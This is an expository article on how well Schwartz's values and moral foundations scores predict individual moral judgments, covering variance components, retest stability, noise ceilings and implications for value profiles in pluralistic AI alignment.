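# How well value typologies predict individual moral and preference judgments

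## Value typologies and how they describe a person

A value typology describes people by a small, fixed set of values or moral concerns. Two of the most widely used come from psychology. Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, distinguishes ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence, and measures how much each one matters to a person. Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, distinguishes five or six areas of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. Both typologies use questionnaires that summarize a person's answers in a small set of scores.

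Two people can have nearly the same value scores and still disagree about an act. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the welfare of people close to them above almost everything else. A colleague has been leaving work early, and when the manager asks where he is, his friend says he is in a meeting. Ana thinks the lie was wrong, while Ben thinks any decent friend would have told it. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) lists honesty and loyalty as expressions of the same value, benevolence. Ana might rate honesty a little above loyalty and Ben the reverse, but averaging the ratings would give them the same benevolence score.

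Describing a person's values now has a practical use in pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve or represent people with differing values. Developers who attempt this need some description of each user. It may be a persona, which is a short description of a person placed in a language model's prompt, or a value profile, which describes the person's values as scores or in free text. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, derive value profiles from texts a user has written and then steer a model's answers to match. Each profile gives a strength for every value in several schemes, including Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. They prefer values to recorded preferences because they regard values as enduring priorities that explain a person's choices, whereas preferences can be superficial and tied to context. If they are right, a person's profile should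 apply across different questions. Psychologists have collected evidence on this for decades, mostly for other purposes.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Obedience, for example, can matter at work, at school and at home. This breadth distinguishes a value from an attitude, which concerns a particular act or object. He derived the ten values from three requirements he believes all people face: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival and welfare of their groups.

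The values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. For example, a person who pursues success (achievement) will often gain authority over others (power). Values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing success for oneself, for instance, tends to get in the way of helping others. Two axes summarise the arrangement. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports finding this basic structure in samples from 67 countries.

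The circle matters for prediction because most acts involve several values at once. In Schwartz's example, going to church can express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it works against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. On this account, whether someone goes to church depends on the balance between these two groups of values rather than on the score for any one value.

The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the circle of values as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many or as few values as they find useful. A refined version of the theory from 2012 has nineteen values.

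| Value | Central goal | Divisions in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
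| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | None |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Adding humility and face, the wish to protect one's public image, brings the total to nineteen values. The finer typology also splits benevolence into caring for members of one's group and being a reliable, trustworthy member of it. This does not obviously distinguish Ana from Ben, since each could claim the second description.

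### Portraits and priorities

Large surveys usually measure these values with a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey, which has polled people across Europe every two years since 2002, uses a 21-item version, documented by the German social science institute GESIS. One of the two benevolence portraits in this version begins "It is important to him to be loyal to his friends" and adds that he wants to devote himself to people close to him. Schwartz deliberately left situations out of the portraits.

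A person's score on a value is the mean of their answers to its items, two for most values and three for universalism. With so few items, the scores are rough. Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, measures how consistent the answers to one scale's items are with each other. By Schwartz's figures, it averages 0.57 in the 21-item version. A 57-item revision reaches 0.77 for the same ten values.

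In its 2025–26 round, the survey adopted a shorter form, described in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025). It has 20 items, each beginning "It is important to this person", and all but one are a single sentence long. The answers can be scored for either ten or nineteen values, but with nineteen, every value except achievement is measured by a single item. The new form also drops the loyalty item. Its benevolence items are about helping the people one is close to and having the full confidence of the people one knows.

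Raw answers carry a further problem. Some people mark "like me" for nearly every portrait, while others are sparing. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores, which means subtracting each person's own average:

centred score = mean of the value's items − mean of all the person's items

Suppose 6 means "very much like me". Ana averages 5.5 on benevolence and 5.0 over the whole questionnaire, while Carla averages 4.5 and 3.5. Ana has the higher raw score, but centring subtracts each person's overall average, which leaves Ana at +0.5 and Carla at +1.0. Carla therefore gives benevolence more priority relative to her other values than Ana does. Schwartz considers this correction critical because, in his theory, people's attitudes and behaviour follow from tradeoffs between competing values.

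Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person's average rating may reflect more than how they use the scale, since someone who rates every value low may simply care less about guiding principles. Centring the ratings, which subtracts this average, could therefore remove a lot of information. Across five samples, the average correlated almost perfectly with the strongest single pattern in the ratings, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation. GESIS recommends centring for comparisons between people and for simple correlations, but raw scores when several values enter one regression, because the regression itself corrects for scale use. A "benevolence score" may therefore mean how much a person cares about those close to them or, if centred, how much more they care about that than about other things. A developer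 who puts the score in a prompt has to know which it is.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory covers narrower ground. Schwartz's list includes pleasure and wealth, which people can pursue without any thought of right and wrong, whereas the foundations concern morality only. Haidt and his co-author Craig Joseph looked for concerns that turned up in lists of virtues from many cultures and that also had a plausible evolutionary explanation. They settled on five:

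- care, a concern with suffering and harm
- fairness, a concern with justice, rights and reciprocity
- loyalty to one's group
- authority, which covers deference to legitimate superiors and respect for tradition
- sanctity, also called purity, a concern with bodily and spiritual contamination

Some versions of the theory add liberty. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which tie people into groups, roles and duties.

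The standard instrument is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ) of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty". In the second part, they agree or disagree with statements, such as that people should stand by family members who have done something wrong. Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5. Each foundation has six items, three from each part, which add up to a score between 0 and 30. A person can score high on all five foundations because the questionnaire doesn't force a tradeoff between them.

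Graham and his co-authors acknowledged that, because introspection is limited, the relevance ratings are best understood as "self-theories about moral judgment" and may not reflect how people actually judge. The statements in the second part were meant to be more concrete, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* (2023) objects that they too are general. The objection is mostly fair. The item closest to a specific case is about a soldier who disagrees with an order, and respondents aren't told what the order is. The two formats also measure somewhat different things. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted them much better once it allowed for the difference between relevance items and judgment items, which means that part of an MFQ score reflects the form of the question.

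Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, rebuilt the questionnaire with data from 25 populations. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and in many countries the old items for a single foundation correlated weakly with one another. Their MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match merit or contribution. A person can care about both. The MFQ-2 has 36 items, six for each of six foundations, and drops the relevance format. Respondents instead mark how well each statement describes them, from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". This measures a person's general outlook better, but respondents still don't judge particular acts.

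### What the scores were meant to do

Haidt and Joseph wanted to explain why moralities differ across cultures and what they have in common, and Graham, Haidt and Nosek then applied the theory to American liberals and conservatives. Schwartz wanted a compact set of motivations that survey researchers could relate to whatever topic they were studying. Neither theory began as a tool for predicting single judgments. Schwartz did expect values to help predict attitudes and behaviour, but as tendencies. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* that people who value benevolence highly do not act benevolently on every occasion. They are more sensitive to situations that call for it, and the value becomes visible in their behaviour added up over time. A poor prediction of one judgment would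 therefore refute neither theory, though it would be evidence against using the scores as a stand-in for the person.

In Schwartz's typology, the types are "types of values", not types of people. Both schemes place a person on several continuous dimensions at once, so Ana might be high on benevolence, middling on security and low on power. Researchers can also look for clusters of people with similar scores and label each cluster, as in *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, a 2025 study that starts from MFQ answers. These labels are cruder, because everyone in a cluster gets the same description even though their scores differ.

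What the scores are supposed to predict also matters. The target might be Ana's general attitude to lying, perhaps averaged over a dozen statements. It might be her judgment of one case, such as how wrong it was, from 1 to 7, for the friend to mislead the manager. Or it might be her choice between two options, such as two pieces of advice that an AI system could have given the friend. The general attitude should be the easiest to predict, because values are also general and averaging over many statements cancels out some of the effects of wording. A judgment of a single case also depends on details that no value questionnaire covers. A choice depends on how the two options compare, and researchers usually score these predictions by the percentage that are correct, where guessing would get 50% on average.

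### Reading a correlation

Most results in this field are correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities go together across people. It is 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

Variance explained, or R², puts the same information in terms of prediction. Someone who knows nothing about individuals does best, in terms of squared error, by guessing the average for everybody. R² is the fraction by which the squared error shrinks once the guesses make use of people's scores:

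R² = 1 − (squared error using the scores ÷ squared error using the average)

For a straight-line prediction from a single predictor, R² is r squared, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance. If people's ratings of the lie typically differ from the average by 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, knowing a score that correlates at 0.3 with those ratings reduces the typical error to about 1.43 points. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, the person with the higher score in a random pair will also give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

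A correlation of that size can still be useful for comparing the averages of large groups, where individual errors largely cancel out, but it is a weak basis for predicting what Ana thinks.

An R² also means little unless the reader knows which variation it covers. If a hundred people each rate fifty acts, much of the variation will come from differences between the acts, since nearly everyone rates murder as worse than rudeness. A predictor that captures only this agreement can reach a high R² without any information about Ana. No predictor of Ana's own answers can be expected to reach 100%, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice.

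## How much of a judgment depends on who is judging

A value profile can help predict a moral judgment only if people differ in that judgment and the differences last. If everyone rated the friend's lie alike, the average rating would predict Ana's answer, and her benevolence score would add nothing. If her answer changed at random from one day to the next, no description of her would help. To find out how much there is to predict, researchers ask many people to rate the same cases and then split the variation in the ratings into parts.

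### Four parts of a rating

Suppose Ana, Carla and Ben rate how wrong three acts at work are, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong).

| | Lying to cover for a friend | Taking office supplies home | Reading a colleague's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 6 |

All three give reading a colleague's messages a 6 or a 7, so part of the variation is simply a difference between cases. Carla is one point harsher than Ana on every act, which is a difference between persons. Ben has the same average as Ana but ranks the acts differently, being lenient about the lie and strict about the supplies. This is person-by-case variation. Finally, Ana might give the lie a 4 if someone asked her again next week, for no reason she could name. That is noise. Each rating is then a sum:

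rating = overall average + case + person + person-by-case + noise

If the four parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance, and each part accounts for a percentage of it.

Group averages hide the person-by-case part. The lie and the supplies both average 4.3 in the table, although Ana and Carla think the lie is clearly worse and Ben thinks the opposite. McManus (2023), in *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale*, objects that when psychologists write that participants judged one act to be worse than another, they often don't report how many did.

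A person's value scores can predict the person part directly, for instance if people who prize conformity judge everything more strictly. The person-by-case part is harder to predict because a person's general scores are the same for every case. Predicting it requires combining those scores with facts about the case, for example by giving loyalty more weight when someone lies for a friend than when someone steals a stapler.

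One round of ratings cannot separate person-by-case variation from noise. Ben's 2 for the lie could be his settled opinion or a slip. If he rates the acts again later, the part of his pattern that recurs counts as person-by-case variation and the part that changes counts as noise. *Measure what Matters* (2025) did not include this step when it compared the answers that language models gave to a set of scenarios under different personas. It traced 39% of the variance to the scenario and 4% to the persona. It warns against treating the remaining 57% as chance, since that probably includes differences in how the personas responded to particular scenarios. The personas therefore account for at least 4% of the variance, and possibly much more.

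### Beholder indices

Johannes Hönekopp, a psychologist who studied whether beauty is in the eye of the beholder, condensed such results into two numbers in 2006. They are known as beholder indices:

b1 = person-by-case ÷ (case + person-by-case)

b2 = (person + person-by-case) ÷ (case + person + person-by-case)

An index above 0.5 means that personal taste contributes more than shared taste. The two indices differ in how they treat someone like Carla, who is harsher about everything. She may find all three acts worse than Ana does, or she may just use the upper end of the scale. Researchers who suspect that the harshness only reflects how she uses the scale use b1, and those who think it is real use b2. The same doubt arises when researchers decide whether to centre value scores. Neither formula has a term for noise, so a high index means that the lasting differences are mostly personal,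 but a person's answers may still be hard to predict.

In an experiment at Princeton University, 124 people recruited online rated the beauty of 50 images on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated them all again. One group saw faces, another saw computer-generated three-dimensional objects, and a third saw grids of randomly coloured squares. The researchers chose these three kinds of image because they expected very different results.

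| Images | Correlation between a rater's first and second ratings | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Random patterns | 0.07 | −0.002 |

Raters partly agreed with one another about the faces. They did not agree at all about the objects, though each rater's own opinions were fairly steady. They disagreed just as much about the patterns, but there their own ratings were inconsistent too. Low agreement between raters is therefore not enough to show that a judgment is personal, since by that measure the objects and the patterns would have looked equally personal. The patterns also produced sizeable differences between raters, because some gave higher numbers throughout, even though their ratings of individual patterns were close to random. Stable differences between raters can thus come from habits in using the scale.

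How much a judgment depends on the rater rather than the case varies heavily with the question and the set of cases. People disagreed about how beautiful the objects were but agreed very closely about how dangerous they looked. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) similarly found that some impressions of faces depend mostly on the rater and others mostly on the face. A more varied set of cases also raises the share of variation due to the case. If a list of workplace acts included a murder, nearly everyone would rate it the worst and that share would jump, although Ana and Ben would still disagree about the lie as much as before. No single percentage can therefore describe how personal moral judgment is in general.

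Based on simulations, the Princeton researchers recommend at least 60 raters and 30 cases for these estimates. More raters do not make up for having too few cases: estimates of how well raters agree with themselves were about as precise with 20 raters and 20 cases as with 100 raters and 10 cases. The researchers also advise more than two rounds of ratings. In a sample that rated faces ten times, b1 averaged about 0.5, but calculations from only two of the ten rounds ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Depending on which two rounds they used, researchers could have concluded that taste in faces was mostly shared or mostly personal.

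### Shares in moral judgments

Few researchers have separated how much a moral judgment depends on the judge, the target and the combination of the two. In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) did this for moral concern, which is how much people think a human, animal or other entity deserves moral consideration. They ran two studies with 836 people from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. All three components explained substantial amounts of variance, and the combination explained about as much as each of the others. An earlier version, *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, also reports that the countries differed little.

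These results suggest that a description of the person could help a lot in predicting their judgments, but a single score for how widely they extend moral concern would miss much of the variation between people. Two people with the same average level of concern may disagree about whether it should go to a fish or to a convicted murderer, and this difference depends on the particular combination of judge and target.

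Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences*, found an even larger person-by-case share. Their cases were six technologies that gather or process data on a large scale, including a small plane that photographs a city every second so that police can trace criminals, and others used in healthcare, banking and hiring. Participants said whether they supported each technology, and then how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and to their beliefs about right and wrong. The researchers call this connection moral relevance. They collected three samples, one of which was more international than the others because they accidentally left the survey open to people outside the United States at first.

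| Sample | Between persons | Between technologies | Person-by-technology | Remainder | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 376 people, United States | 34% | 6% | 41% | 19% | 0.88 |
| 621 people, United States | 29% | 10% | 50% | 11% | 0.83 |
| 589 people, 50 nationalities | 24% | 2% | 56% | 18% | 0.97 |

Whether someone saw a technology such as a surveillance plane as a moral issue depended mostly on the person. On average, about 49% of the variance came from how individuals reacted to particular technologies, 29% from differences between people across all the technologies, and only 6% from differences between the technologies themselves.

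Several features of the study probably push the personal share up. It used only six cases, far fewer than the recommended 30, and all were of one kind. The estimate for differences between technologies is therefore imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 20% in the second sample. The study also measured moral relevance rather than verdicts, and two people can both regard the plane as a serious moral matter but disagree about whether it is wrong.

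Kodapanakkal and colleagues separated out noise by treating the two questions about moral relevance as two measurements of the same thing, rather than by asking people again later. This is enough to estimate the person-by-technology part statistically. But participants answered both questions within moments of each other, so a passing mood or a misreading of the description would affect both answers in the same way, and the analysis would count it as part of the person's view of the technology. Some of the 49% might therefore have disappeared if participants had answered again a week later.

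To explain the differences they had found, the researchers asked participants how angry, disgusted or grateful each technology made them feel, how risky they thought it was, and how relevant each moral foundation was to their position on it. Together, these reactions explained 18% of the person-by-technology variance in the second sample and 6% in the third. General traits such as sensitivity to injustice, combined with each person's average reactions to the technologies, explained more of the variance between persons: 30% and 33% in the same two samples.

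This is discouraging for value profiles. The participants had reported their feelings about the specific technology they were judging, and over four fifths of the person-by-technology variance was still unexplained. A general fairness score contains less information about the case than those feelings do. The result may partly reflect the statistical model, which assumed that anger, for example, has the same effect on everyone. Still, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) also reports small gains from knowing who is judging. Adding rater characteristics, including sex and nationality, raised one model's average log-likelihood from −0.315 to −0.306, which means the probability it assigned to a typical answer rose by less than 1%.

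### Asking the same people again

Asking people the same question on different days gives a better estimate of the noise. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) did this with six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can cause one person's death to save others. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. The 288 participants, most of them British, rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should act, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

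The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. Of the ratings, 49% changed, typically by nearly two points, and 14% crossed the middle of the scale, meaning that the participant switched sides on whether the agent should act. The changes were widespread among participants. Only 5% gave the same rating both times in all six dilemmas, and 54% crossed the middle in at least one.

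A changed rating is not noise if the person changed their mind for a good reason, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants back for a third round. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings.

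*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, also examines the direction of the changes. People who had changed their judgment in one direction tended to change it back, with a slope of −0.39 between one change and the next. The slope would be −0.5 if judgments fluctuated randomly around a fixed opinion, and near 0 if the changes of mind lasted. Most of the change therefore looks like fluctuation, although some may have lasted.

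Philosophers designed the dilemmas to be hard, which might explain why people's ratings of them change. Rehren compared the dilemmas with the agree-or-disagree statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, using data from 127 people who had answered it three times. Correlations for single statements, averaged within each foundation, ranged from 0.68 to 0.73 over two and a half years and from 0.73 to 0.83 over one year. Between 10% and 20% of answers switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Rehren concludes that the two kinds of judgment are about equally stable, but the dilemma ratings were only a week apart, so the general statements look more stable in these data. The comparison is not conclusive, because in a different sample the retest correlations for the five foundations were only 0.46 to 0.75 after a month.

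A person's answers can vary even within one sitting. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) had 80 psychology students answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in under half an hour, using a slider so that they could not simply repeat remembered numbers. Answers varied much more between students than within each student's six rounds. The best-fitting model had one source of fluctuation for care and fairness and another for loyalty, authority and sanctity. A student who scored slightly higher on care in one round, for example, tended to score slightly higher on fairness too. When researchers collect value scores and moral judgments in the same session, both may reflect the same passing state. Their correlation would then be higher than if the value scores came from a profile that a developer had stored months earlier.

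### Stability where people disagree

Two studies of kidney allocation used choices instead of ratings. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described two patients to participants and asked which should receive the only kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and of their details shuffled.

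When nearly everyone preferred the same patient, each person also repeated the same choice about 99% of the time. For controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual choice in roughly 10% to 18% of cases. In one such pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years but had waited three and had no dependents. The first patient was favoured in 53% of the answers.

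These figures limit how much any personal description could improve predictions. In the three controversial pairs of the larger study, which had 82 participants, always guessing the more popular patient would have been right for 53%, 63% and 72% of the answers, while guessing each participant's usual choice would have been right for about 86%, 86% and 88%. A value profile could add at most the difference. In the uncontroversial pairs it could add almost nothing, because the popular choice was already right 99% of the time. A profile could therefore be useful only in the cases where people are least consistent.

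In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured one patient, and changed their answer more often when the details were evenly balanced.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's own choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for those who were steady in both. For the unsteady group, the models also tended to get worse as time passed after training, which suggests that some of the change came from shifting priorities and not just inattention. The researchers point out that choices alone can't distinguish the two, because they don't show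 why someone chose differently. The distinction matters to developers because a person's profile needs updating only if their priorities have changed.

### The noise ceiling

Retest results give a noise ceiling, which is the best prediction that people's inconsistency allows. When many people rate a single case, their ratings differ because of the person part, the person-by-case part and noise. If the noise on one day is unrelated to the noise on another, the retest correlation equals the stable share of these differences:

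retest correlation = (person + person-by-case) ÷ (person + person-by-case + noise)

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's average correlation between last week's answer and this week's is 0.66. At that level, someone who knew every participant's lasting opinion perfectly could explain 66% of the differences between people on a typical dilemma. Last week's answer explains only 44% (0.66 squared), because it is itself a noisy measure of that opinion. A value profile that predicted this week's answer as well as the person's own previous answer does would be doing extremely well.

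The ceiling also helps in interpreting weaker results. A score that correlates at 0.3 with ratings of one dilemma explains 9% of the differences between people. Dividing 9% by 0.66 shows that it explains about 14% of the stable differences. Most of the stable differences remain unexplained, so noise in the ratings can't fully account for the poor prediction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four shares of variance in a large table of ratings are 0.40 for differences between cases, 0.10 for differences between persons, 0.25 for person-by-case differences and 0.25 for noise. The stable personal part is then 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, and b1 is 0.38. If a value profile captures a fifth of that stable personal part, its overall R² is 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07. The same profile could therefore be reported as explaining 20% of the stable personal variance or 7% of the total variance.

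| What the figure measures | Calculation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Profile alone, all variation in the table | 0.07 ÷ 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Profile alone, differences between people on one case | 0.07 ÷ 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Profile alone, stable differences between people | 0.07 ÷ 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Profile plus the average rating of each case, all variation | 0.47 ÷ 1.00 | 0.47 |

The 0.07 is so low partly because 65% of the variance consists of shared views and noise, which no description of a person could explain. Most of the 0.47 (0.40) comes from knowing how people in general rate each case. Adding the profile to those averages reduces the typical error in predicting Ana's rating of one act by about 6%. In this example, even perfect knowledge of everyone's lasting opinions would give an overall R² of only 0.75.

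### What averaging does to a correlation

Some reports make value scores look more accurate than they would be for a single case. Psychologists often ask for judgments of several acts and average them, because an average is a more reliable measure of a person's general outlook. The effect on correlations is large. If a score correlates at r with each of k judgments, and the judgments correlate with one another at c, its correlation with their average is:

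correlation with the average = r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c))

If ten judgments about lying correlate at 0.20 with one another, and a value score correlates at 0.20 with each of them, the score's correlation with their average is 0.20 × √(10 ÷ 2.8), or about 0.38. Averaging the judgments raises the variance explained from 4% to 14% without any change in the score or the people.

The reason is that averaging ten judgments leaves the person part unchanged, since Carla is harsh about all of them. But it shrinks the variance of the noise to a tenth, and that of the person-by-case differences too if they are unrelated from one act to another. In the invented table, general harshness accounts for a sixth of the differences between people on one act and two thirds of the differences between their ten-act averages. Removing noise improves the measurement, but averaging also obscures person-by-case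 differences such as Ben's settled view that this particular lie was fine, which may be exactly what someone wants to predict.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report a typical retest figure of 0.66 for one dilemma, and treat it as replicating a matching result from an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. But Helzer and colleagues had averaged each person's yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas before correlating the two sessions. Averages are normally more stable than the answers that go into them, so single answers in the earlier study probably had a retest figure below 0.66.

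Which correlation matters to a developer depends on what the system has to predict. A score that correlates at 0.38 with the average of ten judgments is a fair guide to how strict Ana is about lying in general. For her view of the friend who covered for a colleague, the relevant correlation is 0.20. At that level, if scores and ratings follow bell curves, the person with the higher score in a random pair also gives the higher rating about 56% of the time.

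## How well Schwartz values predict attitudes and behaviour

Researchers have mostly tested how well Schwartz's values predict general attitudes and what people say they normally do, which are easier targets. They also often average several answers, which raises the correlation.

### Attitudes

In *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality*, Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer pooled earlier research on values and social attitudes, grouping the attitudes by moral foundation. They found that attitudes linked to care and fairness correlate with whether people favour self-focused or other-focused values, and that these correlations vary with the context people live in. A developer could use this to decide which values to look at, but whether a value score helps predict one person's attitudes depends on how large the correlations are.

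Schwartz values correlate modestly with political attitudes. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) used a representative Dutch panel whose members had rated words such as "equality" and "obedient" as guiding principles in their lives. The study grouped the words into eight of the ten Schwartz values and correlated the scores with answers to a single question about left-right orientation. Universalism (−0.22), self-direction (−0.16) and benevolence (−0.14) were associated with being on the left, and conformity (0.17) and achievement (0.06) with being on the right. Universalism, the strongest predictor, explains about 5% of the differences between people in left-right orientation. The value scores were imprecise, especially for self-direction, which had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.18.

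Attitudes to violence look more predictable. Seddig and Davidov (2018), in *Values, Attitudes Toward Interpersonal Violence, and Interpersonal Violent Behavior*, analysed answers from 1,810 young adults in the German city of Duisburg, who rated how harmful it is to hit, intimidate or rob someone. Regarding such acts as harmless correlated at −0.45 with universalism and 0.35 with stimulation. But these are correlations between latent variables, meaning that the statistical model estimates what the correlation would be if the questionnaire measured both things without error. A developer has only the actual scores:

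correlation between scores ≈ latent correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

The reliabilities were 0.58 for universalism and 0.72 for the attitude, so the correlation of −0.45 corresponds to roughly −0.29 between the observed scores. This reduces the variance explained from 20% to about 8%.

### One vote

Although a vote is a single choice, values should predict it relatively well because parties compete over the things that values describe. The largest test, *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024), used data from 20,464 voters in the European Social Survey who had answered the 21-item PVQ and named the party they chose at the last national election. The study scored each vote using political scientists' ratings of the chosen party's positions from 0 to 10. One rating covered economic policy, and another covered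 culture, from parties that favour wide personal freedoms to those that favour tradition and national ways of life.

Beyond age and gender, the ten values explained 8% of the differences between voters within a country in their party's cultural rating, 4% in its economic rating, and 1% in how much it campaigned against elites. Even the 8% reduces the typical error in guessing the cultural position of someone's party by only about 4%.

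Values explained more of the variance among voters with a college degree (13% on culture and 10% on economics) than among other voters (5% and 3%). Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen tentatively suggest that educated voters know better which party matches their priorities. The results also depended on how much the chosen party emphasized cultural issues. Among people who voted for parties that emphasized them, those who prized security tended to choose traditionalist parties (a slope of 0.39). Among people who voted for other parties, the slope was slightly negative (−0.09).

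The ten value scores also overlap. Benevolence, self-direction and achievement were each related to left-right voting as expected when tested alone, but none of them significantly improved the prediction once the other values were in the model. Universalism had the strongest association with voting.

Two Italian studies, the second of them longitudinal, found a similar division. Centre-left voters scored higher on universalism, benevolence and self-direction, and centre-right voters scored higher on security, power, achievement, conformity and tradition. Following people over time matters because choosing a party may also change a person's values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen imagine someone who picks a party because its leader has a nice voice, hears it campaign for environmental regulation, and comes to care more about nature. In the European survey, people described their values after they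 had voted, so the 8% may partly reflect this effect. A profile that a developer collected before an election might predict votes less well.

### What people say they usually do

Psychologists first tested values against behaviour by choosing acts that ought to express each value. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours meant to express them, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Ana's benevolence score would therefore poorly predict even how often she helps people, which is easier to predict than what she thinks of one lie. Schwartz and Butenko later did similar work with the nineteen values. According to Skimina and colleagues, the behaviours formed largely the same circle as the values, which supports the theory's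 account of which motives are compatible.

Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, asked whether other ways of measuring values would predict better. They gave seven instruments to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University, then dropped four, mostly because answers within each scale were too inconsistent. They kept the 57-item PVQ, which gives nineteen scores; the Basic Value Survey, which gives six; and a task that measures social value orientation by having people divide points between themselves and a stranger. The main analysis covered 236 students, 212 of them women.

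| Measure | Helping others | Mental health | Environmental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteen Schwartz values | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Six values (Basic Value Survey) | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Social value orientation | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |

The percentages are adjusted R², which penalizes the number of predictors. Without that penalty, nineteen columns of random numbers would on average explain about 8% of the variance in a sample of this size. Schwartz's values predicted every outcome better than the other two measures did, and adding those measures raised adjusted R² by at most two percentage points. So these rival schemes would not fix the weakness of Schwartz's values as predictors.

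Each outcome was an average of 12 to 20 self-reports. The strongest correlation, 0.48, was between valuing nature and the environmental average. Given how closely the 12 environmental items correlated with one another (an alpha of 0.69), valuing nature would correlate at only about 0.23 with a typical item, such as turning off unused lights.

Skimina and colleagues looked at single acts directly, and did not choose them to suit the values. They asked 703 Polish adults how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, from washing dishes to having a blind date, and compared the answers with scores on the nineteen values. Most correlations were weak after controlling for age and gender. The clearest were for religion and reading:

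- tradition and listening to religious programmes, 0.37
- tradition and praying, 0.34
- self-direction of thought and buying a book, 0.32
- hedonism and getting drunk, 0.26

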